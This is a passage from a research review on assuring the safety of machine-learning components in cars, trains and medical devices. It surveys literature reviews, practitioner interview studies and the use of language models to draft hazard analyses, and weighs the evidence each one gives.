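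Participants also complained about the number of product variants. A replacement control unit fitted five years after a car was built has to work with the software in all the car's other units. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld recommend that firms sell fewer variants and add conformance checks to each short development cycle. They also want future versions of ISO/PAS 8800 to include guidance for continuous development, because the current version is structured for development in sequential stages.

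Two thirds of the participants worked in Sweden, and the researchers relied on participants' own accounts and did not observe their work. Awareness of the specification varied, and the largest group knew the concepts but had no practical experience with them. The study is therefore better evidence of low adoption than of what happens when a firm tries to conform.

### AI that drafts the safety analysis

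Much safety work is writing and cross-checking documents, so language models could plausibly speed it up. Nouri's group built a system that divides a hazard analysis into small tasks and gives each to a language model with its own instructions. Nine experts from three companies reviewed the resulting analyses. The analyses met most of the group's quality measures on average, but some safety requirements were irrelevant or badly worded. The models also misinterpreted specialist terms and handled diagrams poorly.

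The group then had four experts at a carmaker try the system on a new function. A new function is a fairer test because hazard analyses of familiar ones, such as automatic emergency braking, are publicly available and may be in a model's training data. The experts found the system useful but insisted that people review its output.

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) reports mixed results from earlier tests. In one, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed. In another, only 19% to 37% of the scenarios from four leading models were valid. Newer models may do much better. Siddique's main concern, however, is how reviewing a draft affects the engineer.

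In Siddique's account, an AI-written draft narrows the reviewer's thinking in four ways, which together make up the "competence shadow". The draft sets the terms in which the reviewer thinks about failures. Reviewers spend most of their time checking what it contains and little looking for what it omits. When they do think of a hazard the AI didn't mention, they are more likely to doubt themselves and drop it. Managers who see a draft appear in minutes allow less time for the analysis.

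Siddique turns this into a formula. If the AI finds a share *a* of the hazards, an engineer working alone finds a share *h*, and *s* is the fraction of the engineer's ability that survives the four effects, the expected share found is:

Q = a + (1 − a) × h × s

Siddique sets *a* to 0.65 and *h* to 0.85, and multiplies the four effects to get *s*: 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6 ≈ 0.10. The engineer and the AI together then find 68% of the hazards, compared with 85% for the engineer alone. Other ways of working do better:

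| Way of working | Engineers | Hazards found |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer without AI | 1 | 85% |
| AI drafts and engineer reviews | 1 | 68% |
| Engineer analyses and AI handles formatting and cross-references | 1 | 84% |
| Engineers and AI work separately, then combine results | 3 | 88% |
| Engineer analyses first and AI looks for gaps | 1 | 90% |

Siddique based these percentages on plausible illustrative inputs, not measurements, and calls for experiments to replace them. The comparison is also uneven because the 88% is for three engineers. With one engineer, the same formula gives 84%, slightly worse than working without AI. Siddique says reviewing drafts breaks even when the AI finds 74% of the hazards, but the formula above gives a break-even point of 84%.

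The argument depends mostly on how many of the draft's omissions a reviewer notices. If the AI finds 65% of the hazards, reviewing its draft is worse than working alone only if the engineer finds fewer than 57% of the hazards the AI missed. Researchers could measure this by removing known hazards from drafts and counting how many the reviewers put back. Until someone does, asking the engineer to look for hazards first is a sensible precaution, although it takes longer than reviewing a draft and so gives up some of the speed that makes AI attractive.

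It may also be fairer to compare an AI draft with copied material than with the work of an engineer alone. Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld interviewed six more people to evaluate their proposals for using AI in work on ISO/PAS 8800. One interviewee said that engineers usually copy and paste material, and that this causes more errors than giving an AI the context. A copied analysis could narrow an engineer's thinking just as an AI draft does.

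Those six participants already used tools such as Copilot, Claude and Gemini, but mainly for wording and research. They were open to using AI in all five areas of work they discussed:

| Area of work | How helpful AI could be | How much AI could automate |
|---|---|---|
| Safety planning | High | Medium |
| Safety argument | High | Medium |
| Safety requirements | Medium | Low |
| Training and test data | High | High |
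| Verification and validation | Medium | High for verification, medium for validation |

None of them accepted full automation, mainly because an AI can't take legal responsibility. One participant also worried that an AI hazard analysis can read well sentence by sentence and still be technically wrong. Careful review takes time, so the total time saved may be much less than the time saved on writing.

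Nouri also interviewed 29 people from carmakers, suppliers and other firms. They suggested uses ranging from chatbots and translation to hazard analysis, testing and safety arguments. These are early findings about what engineers expect and accept, and none shows that a product became safer.

### AI that writes proofs

A reviewer does not have to trust an AI's judgement if a computer can check its work. A language model can write a formal proof about a program, and a separate proof checker accepts the proof only if every step is valid. Such a proof might show that the program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

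The expert labor required has long been a major obstacle to such proofs. Experts spent 20 person-years verifying seL4, an operating system kernel. If AI can write and repair proofs with little human effort, developers could recheck them after each code change instead of relying only on tests. People would still have to confirm that the proved property is the one that matters for safety, and that the hardware behaves as assumed in the proof.

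Proofs don't solve the hardest part of keeping a learned component safe as it changes. A proof might show that the software running the carmaker's pedestrian detector never crashes, and it could still hold after retraining because the code is the same. But the detector has no complete specification to be proved against, so the carmaker would still have to find the 50 newly missed pedestrians by testing.

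## What do the literature reviews find?

The largest literature reviews of AI safety assurance cover hundreds of papers. They give a good picture of which methods researchers study, but not of how often companies use them.

### How a systematic review works

In a systematic review, researchers write a question and turn it into a search string, a combination of words that a paper must contain. They run the search in several databases and keep or reject each paper according to stated rules. They extract the same kinds of information from every paper they keep, and combine it by counting or by grouping similar findings. Other researchers can repeat or object to these steps.

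*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, by a team mostly from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency, examines how people construct safety cases for AI. The team searched for papers that contained at least one word from each of three groups, which covered safety, structured arguments, and AI or software. They also followed citations from papers they already knew.

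| Step | Change | Papers left |
|---|---|---|
| Search of four databases | +1,235 | 1,235 |
| Citations from nine known papers | +807 | 2,042 |
| Duplicates, editorials and similar items | −264 | 1,778 |
| Papers that met a rule for exclusion | −1,588 | 190 |
| Papers that failed the rules for inclusion | −113 | 77 |
| Suitable papers among 1,070 from reference lists | +46 | 123 |
| Papers with a low quality score | −11 | 112 |

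At least two people checked the selection decisions at each step, but the result still depends heavily on the search string and the selection rules. *Safety Assurance of Artificial Intelligence-Based Systems* (Silva Neto, Camargo and colleagues, 2022), one of the largest reviews, excluded papers containing the word "drug" to keep out pharmaceutical research. That rule would also remove a paper on an infusion pump if its abstract mentioned the drug in the pump. The review also excluded preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Preprints make up almost a third of the CSIRO team's final set (35 of 112), so excluding them would have changed that review considerably.

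Reviewers of industrial practice often add grey literature, such as manuals, blogs and reports, because companies tend to describe their work there. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) notes that new ways of adapting AI models often appear in grey literature months or years before they appear in a formal paper. A review that combines academic and grey sources is called multivocal. Researchers can decide whether they need one with a checklist of seven questions, which *Bridging the Silos of Digitalization and Sustainability by Twin Transition* (2025) applies to another subject. One "yes" is enough, for example if practitioners have written a lot about the topic. The drawback of grey literature is its quality, since a company's blog post about its own product is partly advertising.

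### What the main reviews cover

Silva Neto and colleagues, from the University of São Paulo, looked for work on assuring AI-based systems in any sector. In *Design and Automatic Generation of Safety Cases of ML-Enabled Autonomous Driving Systems*, a master's thesis at York University in Toronto, Sivakumar (2024) counted and mapped studies of safety cases from 2012 to 2022, whether or not they involved AI. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) reviewed AI safety research in general, and argue that the field covers much more than the risk of human extinction.

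Two reviews from 2026 include grey literature. *The AI Safety Paradox* (Coldicutt, Anyamele and colleagues, 2026), produced for the Lloyd's Register Foundation, a British charity that supports engineering safety, covers the use of AI in engineered systems. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) covers how organisations monitor learned components after release, in safety-critical systems and elsewhere.

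| Review | Sources kept | Fields covered | What is most prominent | Closest figure on real use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva Neto and colleagues | 329 | Any sector | Neural networks, in 78 of the 144 top-rated papers | Top-rated papers mainly propose new methods |
| Sivakumar | 224 | Mainly cars and aircraft, with some medical, rail and nuclear work | Goal Structuring Notation and reusable argument patterns | Four of the five commonest author affiliations are universities |
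| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | 383 | General methods | New algorithms with test results (30%) | Real-world testing in 7 papers (1.8%) |
| *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* | 112 | AI of all kinds, including language models | Test results as evidence | At most 10% link safety claims to monitoring in operation |
| Coldicutt and colleagues | 333 | Infrastructure, work and the environment | Harms outside the product itself | Sources include news and think-tank reports |
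| Naveed and colleagues | 94 | Machine learning in production | Monitoring of the model, more than the rest of the system | 9 of 78 approaches tested in live production |

The figures in the last column all suggest that such studies are rare, though none is a direct count of real products. Naveed and colleagues' figures are the most striking, because 57 of their 94 sources are grey literature, where one would expect more practical experience. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring method or tool, 45 report no formal evaluation and 24 report only offline or controlled tests. For generative AI, most of the evidence comes from grey literature and vendors' claims.

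The older reviews are now mainly of historical interest. Silva Neto and colleagues searched the literature in August 2022, before ISO/PAS 8800 existed, and compared their work with 15 earlier reviews. Tambon, Laberge and colleagues' *How to certify machine learning based safety-critical systems?* and Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues' *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* were published in 2022.

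*Artificial Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems in Industrial and Transportation Domains* (Perez-Cerrolaza, Abella and colleagues, 2023) surveys work on factories and transport. The team included people from the certification firm Exida and the company Maspatechnologies, as well as Markus Borg, lead author on the SMIRK paper. Reviewers with industrial experience may be better at judging whether a method is workable, but they can only review what others have written.

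### What researchers propose

Silva Neto and colleagues sort the proposals into five approaches:

- test the AI extensively without looking inside it;
- confine its outputs to a safe range with conventional equipment, as a safety cage does;
- design the AI itself to fail safely;
- analyse its internal workings with the help of methods that explain its decisions;
- organise assurance across the whole life cycle, often by combining the other four.

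Testing from the outside is the simplest of these, because testers do not need to understand the network. In one project that the review describes, testers drove a robotic vehicle along a 100-metre course with obstacles, and it collided in nearly 1% of scenarios. The researchers concluded that such tests could only be a starting point. Another group used AI to select test cases, which cut the effort by 99% and still covered 90% of the safety-critical cases, though the missing 10% could include the most important ones.

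Safety cages also have practical problems. One group derived limits for a mobile robot that works alongside people, but the robot could not observe some of the quantities the limits required. In physical tests, it violated some safety requirements even while it stayed within the limits it did have.

Reviewers broadly agree that developers need a combination of methods. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) cites a systematic review of certification that found no single method is enough at every level of criticality. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) reports a mixture of safety arguments, runtime monitoring, human review and renewed certification.

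The CSIRO team identified three recurring weaknesses in the safety cases it reviewed. Many include the claim that a system is no worse than some alternative, but don't show that the alternative was safe or set a numerical limit. Many also leave out basic facts about the evidence, such as how recent it is, how much it covers and whether someone independent produced it. This could reflect the length of a journal article, because an author may leave out details that are in the full safety case. Few connect their claims to monitoring in operation, so most don't specify in advance which observations should reopen the argument.

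Coldicutt and colleagues are more concerned with harms that a product's safety case would normally leave out. Studies in China, the United States and Germany found that workers' exposure to robots correlates with depression and substance abuse. A safety case for a warehouse robot could show that collisions are rare without mentioning these harms. They also argue that buyers often can't assess an AI product properly because suppliers don't disclose where the training data came from or who labelled it. They find that pressure to release products quickly can lead developers to neglect assurance, though they acknowledge that AI in engineered systems gets much more scrutiny than consumer AI.

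This is a broad survey of concerns rather than a systematic review. The team limited its literature search to 20 days and gives no search string, so others can't repeat it. Coldicutt's *An End-to-End View of AI Safety* planned follow-up interviews and workshops for March to June 2026. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Forthcoming foresight review on the safe adoption of AI* expected the project's findings in June 2026.

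### Where the reviews disagree

*Artificial intelligence in safety-critical systems* (Wang and Chung, 2022) reviewed 92 articles and found that Bayesian networks and deep neural networks were the most widely used techniques. A Bayesian network is a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link. But among the papers that Silva Neto and colleagues rated highest, only 9% dealt with Bayesian and similar probabilistic models, while more than half dealt with neural networks.

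Both results can be right, because the two teams asked different questions. Wang and Chung asked how people apply AI in safety-critical systems, and engineers have long used Bayesian networks to analyse risk. Silva Neto and colleagues asked how people show that the AI itself is safe, which is hardest for neural networks.

Selection rules also affect how many papers a review includes. *A Systematic Literature Review About the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*, an older review on autonomous vehicles, retrieved 4,870 papers and kept 59. Silva Neto and colleagues started with a similar number, 5,090, and kept 329. They were deliberately generous when screening abstracts, and after reading the full texts they rated 115 of the 329 as low quality. Their rating depends partly on how relevant a paper was to their own aims, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean bad research.

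Reviewers sometimes use the same word for different things. Naveed and colleagues use "monitoring" to mean collecting and analysing data from a system in operation. In the review by Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, "lack of monitoring" is the second most common risk, with 72 papers, but that category includes privacy violations and methods for explaining a network's decisions. Adding the two sets of papers together would greatly overstate the amount of research on runtime monitors.

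The search words can also affect the ranking. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched for "safe", "robust" and "align", and the most common risk they found was noise and outliers in data, with 110 papers. "Robust" is the usual word for a method that copes with noisy data, so searching for it probably explains part of the result. They also excluded papers whose contribution was specific to one application, which would rule out much of the work on trains or medical devices.

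### Published often, used rarely

Suppose 100 companies check their safety requirements by hand and publish nothing about it, while five university groups each publish four papers on a novelty detector that no company has adopted. A reviewer would correctly count 20 papers on the detector and none on the manual checks, but couldn't tell from that count which method is more common in industry.

Researchers get credit for new ideas, so they have little reason to report that an old method worked as usual. This fits the finding by Silva Neto and colleagues that the top-rated papers mainly propose their own methods rather than apply someone else's. It may also explain why only two of those 144 papers were specifically about decision trees, simple models that people can read as a series of yes-or-no questions. A company could use a decision tree in a safety function without meeting any problem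 interesting enough to publish.

Publication bias distorts literature reviews as well as accounts of single projects. *Scalability and Maintainability Challenges and Solutions in Machine Learning* (2025) points out that positive results are easier to publish and that developers of a method have a stake in reporting it.

One active group can also account for many papers. Denney is first author of six of the 15 most cited studies in Sivakumar's collection, and several of those six concern tools for building safety cases for aircraft. Only one of the 15 titles mentions industrial experience. The citations show that Denney's work has influenced other researchers, but they don't measure how many aircraft manufacturers use the tools.

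*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* uses SMIRK, a demonstration system, as its automotive example of a safety case combined with a runtime monitor. SMIRK has only braked for simulated pedestrians, but a reader could easily take the example as evidence of what carmakers do.

Complete safety cases for real products are scarce in the literature for other reasons. Sivakumar notes that companies worry about exposing a system's design to competitors or attackers. Safety cases can also be enormous. One for an air traffic control system had more than 500 pages and about 400 supporting documents. Sivakumar wrote a safety case for other researchers to work with, using three of the six AMLAS stages. It covers a learned component in a scale-model car that crosses an indoor junction.

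Counts by country have the same weakness. Sivakumar found few authors from Norway, but suggests that the country protects people through strict regulations and other safety procedures. The small number of papers does not show that Norwegian engineers neglect safety.

There is some direct evidence of a gap between research and practice. The most prominent standards in Sivakumar's collection include ISO 26262 for cars, DO-178C for aircraft software and the general IEC 61508. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* (2025) surveyed developers. Of the 41 who answered a question about certification, 24% (about ten) said their system had gone through it. They named NASA standards, a guide to computer security and internal company standards, but none of those three. Ten people are too few to represent any industry, and the answers may mostly reflect who took part.

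Paper counts are more useful for tracking research itself. They show that work on assuring AI-based systems grew quickly from 2016, and that the number of papers on safety cases for AI rose sharply from 2024. Reviews can also help a developer choose a method. Naveed and colleagues found that most published monitoring tools have no reported test in live operation, so a developer considering one can allow time to test it. Researchers would have to ask companies, or examine their unpublished safety cases, to find out how many already use the tool.

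## What do practitioners say they do?

Published papers are a poor guide to everyday work, so some researchers have asked developers directly. Most of these studies are small sets of interviews. They record what developers say about their work, which may differ from what an observer would see.

### Requirements that follow the software

Developers who follow AMLAS derive a component's requirements from hazards, but others start building before they have detailed requirements. Between December 2021 and April 2022, Habibullah, Gay and colleagues held seven group interviews with 19 specialists from five companies that work on driving automation. One engineer rejected the classical approach because "it will be impossible to capture the behavior of autonomous vehicle with requirements". That engineer's team starts with a rough goal, such as driving a particular route, then builds some algorithms,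 tries them out, and learns from the tests how the car ought to behave. Carmakers' staff in the Chalmers study of ISO/PAS 8800 also described teams that write the software first.

Early testing can reveal situations that nobody would have thought to list. But a requirement written after the tests may only describe what the car already does, in which case passing it is little evidence that the car is safe.

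Other interviewees break requirements down step by step, but get stuck when they reach the learned component. One could work out roughly how accurate a function had to be, but not how precisely people had to label the training images, because that depends on how the software uses the labels. The labelling requirement passes through several teams before it reaches the labellers, and details get lost. Labellers then face questions nobody has settled, such as which lane a vehicle is in while changing lanes. Clients also send them precise accuracy requirements that are impossible to meet with the images supplied.

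Written requirements also go out of date. Saeeda and Abraham (2026), in *Requirements Debt in AI-Enabled Perception Systems Development*, interviewed 13 practitioners and 3 researchers between March and June 2025 about the systems vehicles use to sense their surroundings. "Requirements debt" is their name for the backlog that builds up when a team changes its models or sensors faster than it updates and rechecks the specification. For example, a team that switches to a lidar with a different range may have to recalibrate the software that combines lidar and camera data. One interviewee said that risk analyses give different scores as the tools and methods change. Another said that Euro NCAP's car safety tests used to be the only ones that mattered, but countries now have their own variations. A manufacturer may therefore need several versions of the same requirements.

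Saeeda and Abraham name more than ten kinds of debt, but most of the quotations they print describe changing technology, and few describe a document or test that fell behind. For instance, their evidence for "verification debt" is a remark that computing will one day move to quantum machines. The study is therefore better evidence that requirements keep changing than of how much checking is left unfinished as a result.

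### Keeping test data separate

Even if a separate group holds the verification data, as AMLAS requires, test results can mislead when the test images are too similar to the training images, a problem known as data leakage. It happens easily with cars because a camera takes many nearly identical pictures of the same street. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026) interviewed ten engineers from two teams at a carmaker for *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*. One of them had pooled the images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Such a split puts near copies of the same scene in both sets, so the model can score well by remembering scenes.

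All six interviewees who prepared data or built and tested models had come across leakage, either at work or in their own projects. The two system designers and two verification engineers had not, and one of the designers said that the job didn't require thinking about it. One engineer had deliberately let the two sets overlap in a pilot study because there was too little data, but that model was never released.

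The teams use software to look for similar images, or group images by location so that all the pictures of a street go into the same set. But Babu and colleagues found that prevention depends more on experience than on formal policy. Some engineers become suspicious only when a result looks too good to be true, which catches only severe leakage. Suppose a detector finds 99% of pedestrians in familiar scenes and 90% in new ones. If a fifth of the test images show familiar scenes, the measured rate is 91.8%. That figure wouldn't look suspicious, yet it could pass a 91% requirement that the detector fails in new scenes.

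The leakage that interviewees had seen in industry was discovered during feasibility studies and pilots, long before production. Babu and colleagues think this suggests that the company's later controls are effective. But interviewees could only report leakage that somebody had noticed, so the study can't show how much reached production undetected.

### Who checks the labels?

Developers also have to find wrong labels among more images than people can inspect. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations between April and June 2026. Nine of the 16 worked on cars or other safety-critical AI. One engineer described training a model on the labelled data, then running it over the whole collection. People check and correct the labels that differ unusually strongly from the model's predictions before the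 next round of training.

Checking labels against a model's predictions finds errors on a scale that manual review could not match. But the model was trained on the same kind of labels. If labellers consistently overlook people sitting on the ground, the model will probably miss them too, and the check will not flag the missing labels.

A more serious gap can arise when some data is impossible to collect. One interviewee analyses crashes recorded by a fleet of vehicles. The most violent crashes destroy the recording equipment, so the team could examine 10,000 crashes and still lack the worst 10%. The interviewee estimates that these account for 95% of the fatal accidents. More driving would add records of minor crashes without filling this gap.

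Several interviewees also said that each team is responsible for one data source, model or check, and nobody is responsible for the whole chain. A defect can then pass through several stages that each look correct. If a car brakes for no reason, someone has to trace the error back through the model to the training data and the labels. Gopinath and colleagues found that tracing errors is even harder in end-to-end systems, where one network turns camera images into driving commands and engineers can't test the intermediate steps separately.

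### Monitoring and slow repairs

The largest of these surveys, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), is mostly about systems that can't injure anyone. It received online answers from 91 people in 11 countries. The field respondents mentioned most often was education (27%), and only 12% had worked in healthcare.

Most respondents (77%) said they monitored their systems after release. Of all respondents, 47% used automated tools, 19% monitored by hand, and 9% relied on complaints and other feedback from users. Naveed and colleagues cite an earlier survey of 188 practitioners, by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most models in use had no monitoring. The 77% figure comes from a survey about monitoring, which probably attracted people who do it. That survey also counted people instead of models, so someone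 who monitored one model and neglected four others would still count as monitoring.

About three quarters of respondents who monitored their systems reported failures in operation, compared with just under half of those who did not. The most likely explanation is that monitoring reveals failures that would otherwise go unnoticed, so a company that reports no failures may have had some it did not detect. Some teams may also have started monitoring because of a bad failure.

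Detecting and fixing a problem took up to two days for 60% of respondents and three days or more for the rest. That delay may be tolerable for a website's recommendations, but a robot with the same fault would have to stop or work under tighter limits until it was repaired. Respondents also complained about false alarms, which can lead people to ignore real ones, and about the work of choosing alarm thresholds. Only about a third of the 91 respondents answered the question about these difficulties.

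Developers of safety-critical systems have the more basic problem of deciding what to monitor. Heyn et al. (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten people, including functional safety specialists, about safety-critical machine learning. They reported unclear conditions for runtime checks, too little insight into why a model makes a decision, and a lack of technical guidance in safety standards. Monitors also take up computing power, which is limited in a car.

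### Building on someone else's model

Many developers now adapt a model that another organisation has trained. For *AI Safety in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Lin and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 of these developers, surveyed another 86, and classified 874 reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Eleven of the 18 interviewees worked only on language software, which is more likely to fail by producing offensive text than by causing a collision.

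Survey respondents rated every concern as important, but gave the highest scores to problems that rarely appear in the incident reports:

| Concern | Importance out of 5 | Share of incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Content of the data used to adapt the model | 4.56 | 7.6% |
| Private data leaking from the model | 4.55 | 2% |
| Content of the data the model first learned from | 4.52 | 0.5% |
| Deliberate misuse | 4.35 | 27.7% |
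| Storage and transfer of data | 4.35 | 3.1% |
| Unreliable behaviour | 4.27 | 50.3% |
| Harmful, biased or inappropriate output | 4.24 | 32.4% |
| Irresponsible or unintended use | 4.21 | 30.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one incident can involve several problems. The contrast is smaller than it looks because the importance scores are very close together, and because people who report incidents see the failure but usually not its cause. If a car misses a pedestrian in fog because its training data contained too little fog, the report will probably describe unreliable behaviour. The low score for unintended use is harder to explain this way, because users can see it happening.

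Awareness did not always lead to careful practice. Fourteen of the 18 interviewees described testing their model's safety, but for some this meant asking it a few random questions. Only five described looking into a model's background before using it, and three described examining the data. Eight trusted the model's supplier to have followed good practice. Rules for protecting data also varied a lot. One developer's company required datasets to be encrypted before transfer, while a small team had only a verbal agreement that devices holding sensitive data would stay in the office.

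Gao and colleagues conclude that developers often do inadequate work in the early stages, when they assess risks and choose a model. This is plausible, but it depends mainly on the interviews, and interviewees may have done checks they didn't mention. The survey of 86 people does not confirm the conclusion, because it asked only about practices that at least half of the interviewees had mentioned, which left out the early checks.

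### Driving systems that keep learning

Most developers freeze a model before release. For *Safety assurance for automated driving systems that can adapt using machine learning*, Ballingall, Sarvi and Sweatman (2023) asked experts from regulators and industry in several countries how to handle cars whose driving software keeps learning while in service. The experts strongly supported requiring developers to provide a safety case. They also wanted operators to maintain a safety management plan for as long as the system is in use.

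The experts strongly supported letting a car's software adapt within limits that a regulator has approved in advance, an approach much like the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. They disagreed about whether a person should oversee each change. They also doubted that anyone could define the limits well enough, and that regulators could acquire and keep the necessary expertise.

These are opinions about what the rules should be, so they are little evidence of what companies do now. They show that safety cases have support beyond the researchers who study them. But the doubts concern the hardest part of the proposal. A limit such as "never exceed 50 km/h" is easy to write and check, whereas a limit on how a network's recognition of pedestrians may change would need the kind of specification that developers say they can't write.

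### How good is good enough?

Practitioners in several of these studies did not know what level of performance would be acceptable. One driving specialist interviewed by Habibullah and colleagues wondered whether finding 99% of objects was enough, and how to weigh missed objects against false detections. Another objected that ISO 26262 requires a product to always be correct and does not allow a statistical target. A developer in Gao and colleagues' study said, "There is no metric to decide if the model is safe enough."

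Without an agreed level, people make their own rules. In Saeeda and Abraham's study, an engineer at Volvo estimated accuracy in every scenario and used the worst result. A machine-learning engineer at Cruise, a robotaxi developer, accepted a decline in one area in exchange for a more important improvement elsewhere. The two rules could lead to opposite decisions about a retrained detector that finds more road workers but fewer children at dusk. The second rule also requires someone to decide whose safety matters more, and the engineer doesn't say who in the published remarks.

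Some companies may have precise targets that they keep secret. Habibullah and colleagues' interviewees could not discuss their targets because of confidentiality. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell a company that has no target from one that won't publish its target.

### Different teams, different meanings

The National Academies committee found little contact between machine-learning researchers and safety engineers, and the interviews suggest how this affects projects. In Babu and colleagues' study, machine-learning engineers thought of leakage as overlap between two sets of images, while designers and verification engineers were more concerned with whether the data covered every scenario. Both checks are necessary, because a verifier could approve a test set that includes rain, snow and darkness without knowing that half of the streets also appear in the training data.

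One interviewee told Habibullah and colleagues that control engineers want to test in a real vehicle, while software developers start from data. Another said that engineers who aren't safety specialists find it hard to see what the safety standard means for their daily work. Henriksson, Borg and Englund (2018), in *Automotive safety and machine learning*, had already identified three changes that they considered critical for using ISO 26262 with machine learning.

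The gaps extend to suppliers. A carmaker can ask a supplier for the safety argument behind a component and review it jointly. But one interviewee had never received a study showing that a satellite positioning product met a safety integrity level, and described choosing a supplier as a "leap of faith". This lack of evidence could undermine safeguards that depend on positioning, such as a monitor that allows automated driving only on motorways.

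### Trains, hospitals and robots

Railway staff view safety differently from car developers. For *Insights from Railway Professionals*, Hunter, McDermid and Burton (2025) interviewed eight people in Britain, including drivers, route designers and union safety staff. All eight considered driving a train fundamentally different from driving a car. Train drivers have to know where the signals and level crossings are, and how fast to enter each station, kilometres before these come into view. Learning a new route takes weeks or months and ends with an exam. A camera that detects obstacles as well as a driver would therefore do only part of the job, although a map could supply some of the route knowledge.

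Hunter and colleagues recruited their interviewees through ASLEF, the train drivers' union, whose members could lose their jobs to driverless trains. None of the interviewees develops AI. They did not think railways were ready to remove drivers, but they welcomed technology that would help drivers read signs and signals.

The interviews also show that the railway relies heavily on experience. Two people who had worked on new lines said that designers follow guidelines from previous routes and update them after an incident. Designers can't learn from earlier routes how a neural network will fail. The union's safety staff had different worries, such as ageing embankments and drivers who go four hours without a toilet break. One pointed out that closing a line for safety reasons can increase the total risk, because some passengers will drive instead.

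Medicine has many interview studies, but few are with the people who build the products. *Responsibility and Regulation* (2024) draws on four interviews, with a software specialist at a medical device regulator and three members of a manufacturer's team that had brought a learned image classifier to market. Researchers more often interview users. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* reports interviews from April to June 2024. *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review, includes a British study of safety assurance by Sujan and colleagues, whose 26 participants included four nurses and two pharmacists. Clinicians can describe failures they have seen, but they usually can't know how the manufacturer chose its test data.

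*Runtime Verification and Field-based Testing for ROS-based Robotic Systems* (2024) surveyed 55 developers and quality assurance staff who use ROS, a common software framework for robots. The researchers sent 1,032 emails and also advertised on a forum, so at most about one in twenty of the people they emailed replied. They found about 300 of those people through academic papers, which probably makes the answers less typical of industry.

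*The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) reports interviews with 15 experts who work between AI development and certification. It examines whether tools that explain a model's decisions could help with certification. A developer in Habibullah and colleagues' study said the team was trying to get the whole system working first and would look into why it works later, which suggests one obstacle to using such tools.

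None of these studies focuses on aviation. One reason may be that few aviation engineers have yet taken a learned component through certification, since the industry's own standard is still a draft.

What counts as good data also depends on the sector. An interviewee in Gopinath and colleagues' study who worked on general-purpose language models would not accept a dataset without clear legal rights to use it. The automotive interviewees prioritized well-calibrated sensors and data that represented real driving.

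### The same few companies

Much of the evidence about cars comes from western Sweden. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology or the University of Gothenburg took part in the studies of requirements, data leakage and data quality described above, and in the ISO/PAS 8800 study. Habibullah and colleagues recruited participants through open calls to the Swedish car industry and through people they knew. Three of these researchers work for the Swedish companies Zenseact and Kognic, which also employed some of the people Saeeda and Abraham interviewed. Three of the five researchers in the data leakage study work for Volvo Cars.

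Saeeda and Abraham describe their sample as 13 international automotive companies and three research institutes, but their list names 11 companies. Twelve of the 16 interviewees worked for Swedish companies or institutes.

Agreement between these studies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups in different countries would be. The participants are mostly anonymous, so readers can't tell whether someone took part in more than one study. Habibullah and colleagues' seven group interviews, which had 19 participants, have also appeared in at least three papers, each on different themes. A reader who treated each paper as a separate study could count 57 participants.

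Some evidence comes from elsewhere. In *The Science of Testing*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues interviewed 18 experts on driver assistance and automated driving from across the industry's supply chain. *Detective Work We Shouldn't Have to Do* (2026) covers data quality under regulation through 14 practitioners, all based in the European Union. Most respondents to the monitoring survey were in Pakistan, Australia and the United States, but few worked on safety-critical systems.

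The effects of country and sector are hard to separate. If Swedish car engineers and Australian software developers describe different habits, the cause could be the law, the product or the local industry. Swedish carmakers buy many components from suppliers, so their staff talk a lot about requirements that get lost between companies. A robotaxi company that develops its own sensors and software may have fewer of these problems but more of others, such as judging its own work too generously.

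## How are findings from the literature checked with practitioners?

Researchers take findings from a literature review or ten interviews to practitioners and ask what is wrong or missing. They do this to find out whether the findings hold beyond the published research or the people interviewed. The check is most useful when the practitioners' answers could change the findings.

### What each method can detect

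| Method | What it can reveal | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Returning results to interviewees | Misquotations and misunderstandings | Anything the interviewees don't know or left out |
| Expert workshop | Missing items and unclear categories | Views people won't voice in front of colleagues or clients |
| Survey that rates findings | How opinions vary among more people | Practices the questionnaire doesn't list |
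| Delphi rounds | Disagreements that persist after experts see each other's reasons | Errors that all the experts share |
| Trial of a guideline | Steps that are unclear, costly or ineffective | Problems in other kinds of project |
| Comparison with company documents | Differences between what people say and what they record | Work that nobody recorded |
| Direct observation | Shortcuts and informal habits | Rare events, and habits people change when watched |

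Researchers often return results to interviewees, a practice called member checking that takes little effort. David Thomas, a specialist in research methods at the University of Auckland, found little evidence in 2017 that it improved findings, although it helps researchers get approval for quotations. Henriksson and colleagues sent transcripts back to the two car safety experts they had interviewed. The experts could correct the record of what they had said, but this couldn't show whether other experts agreed.

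In the same study, a check with experts did change a finding. Salay and colleagues had listed seven methods in ISO 26262 that would need adapting for machine learning. Henriksson's team sent the list to the two experts, collected written answers and then interviewed them. The resulting recommendations treat three of the seven methods (static code analysis and two measures of code coverage) as already covered by current tools. The answers of two experts can show that the original list is open to dispute, but they can't settle which methods need adapting.

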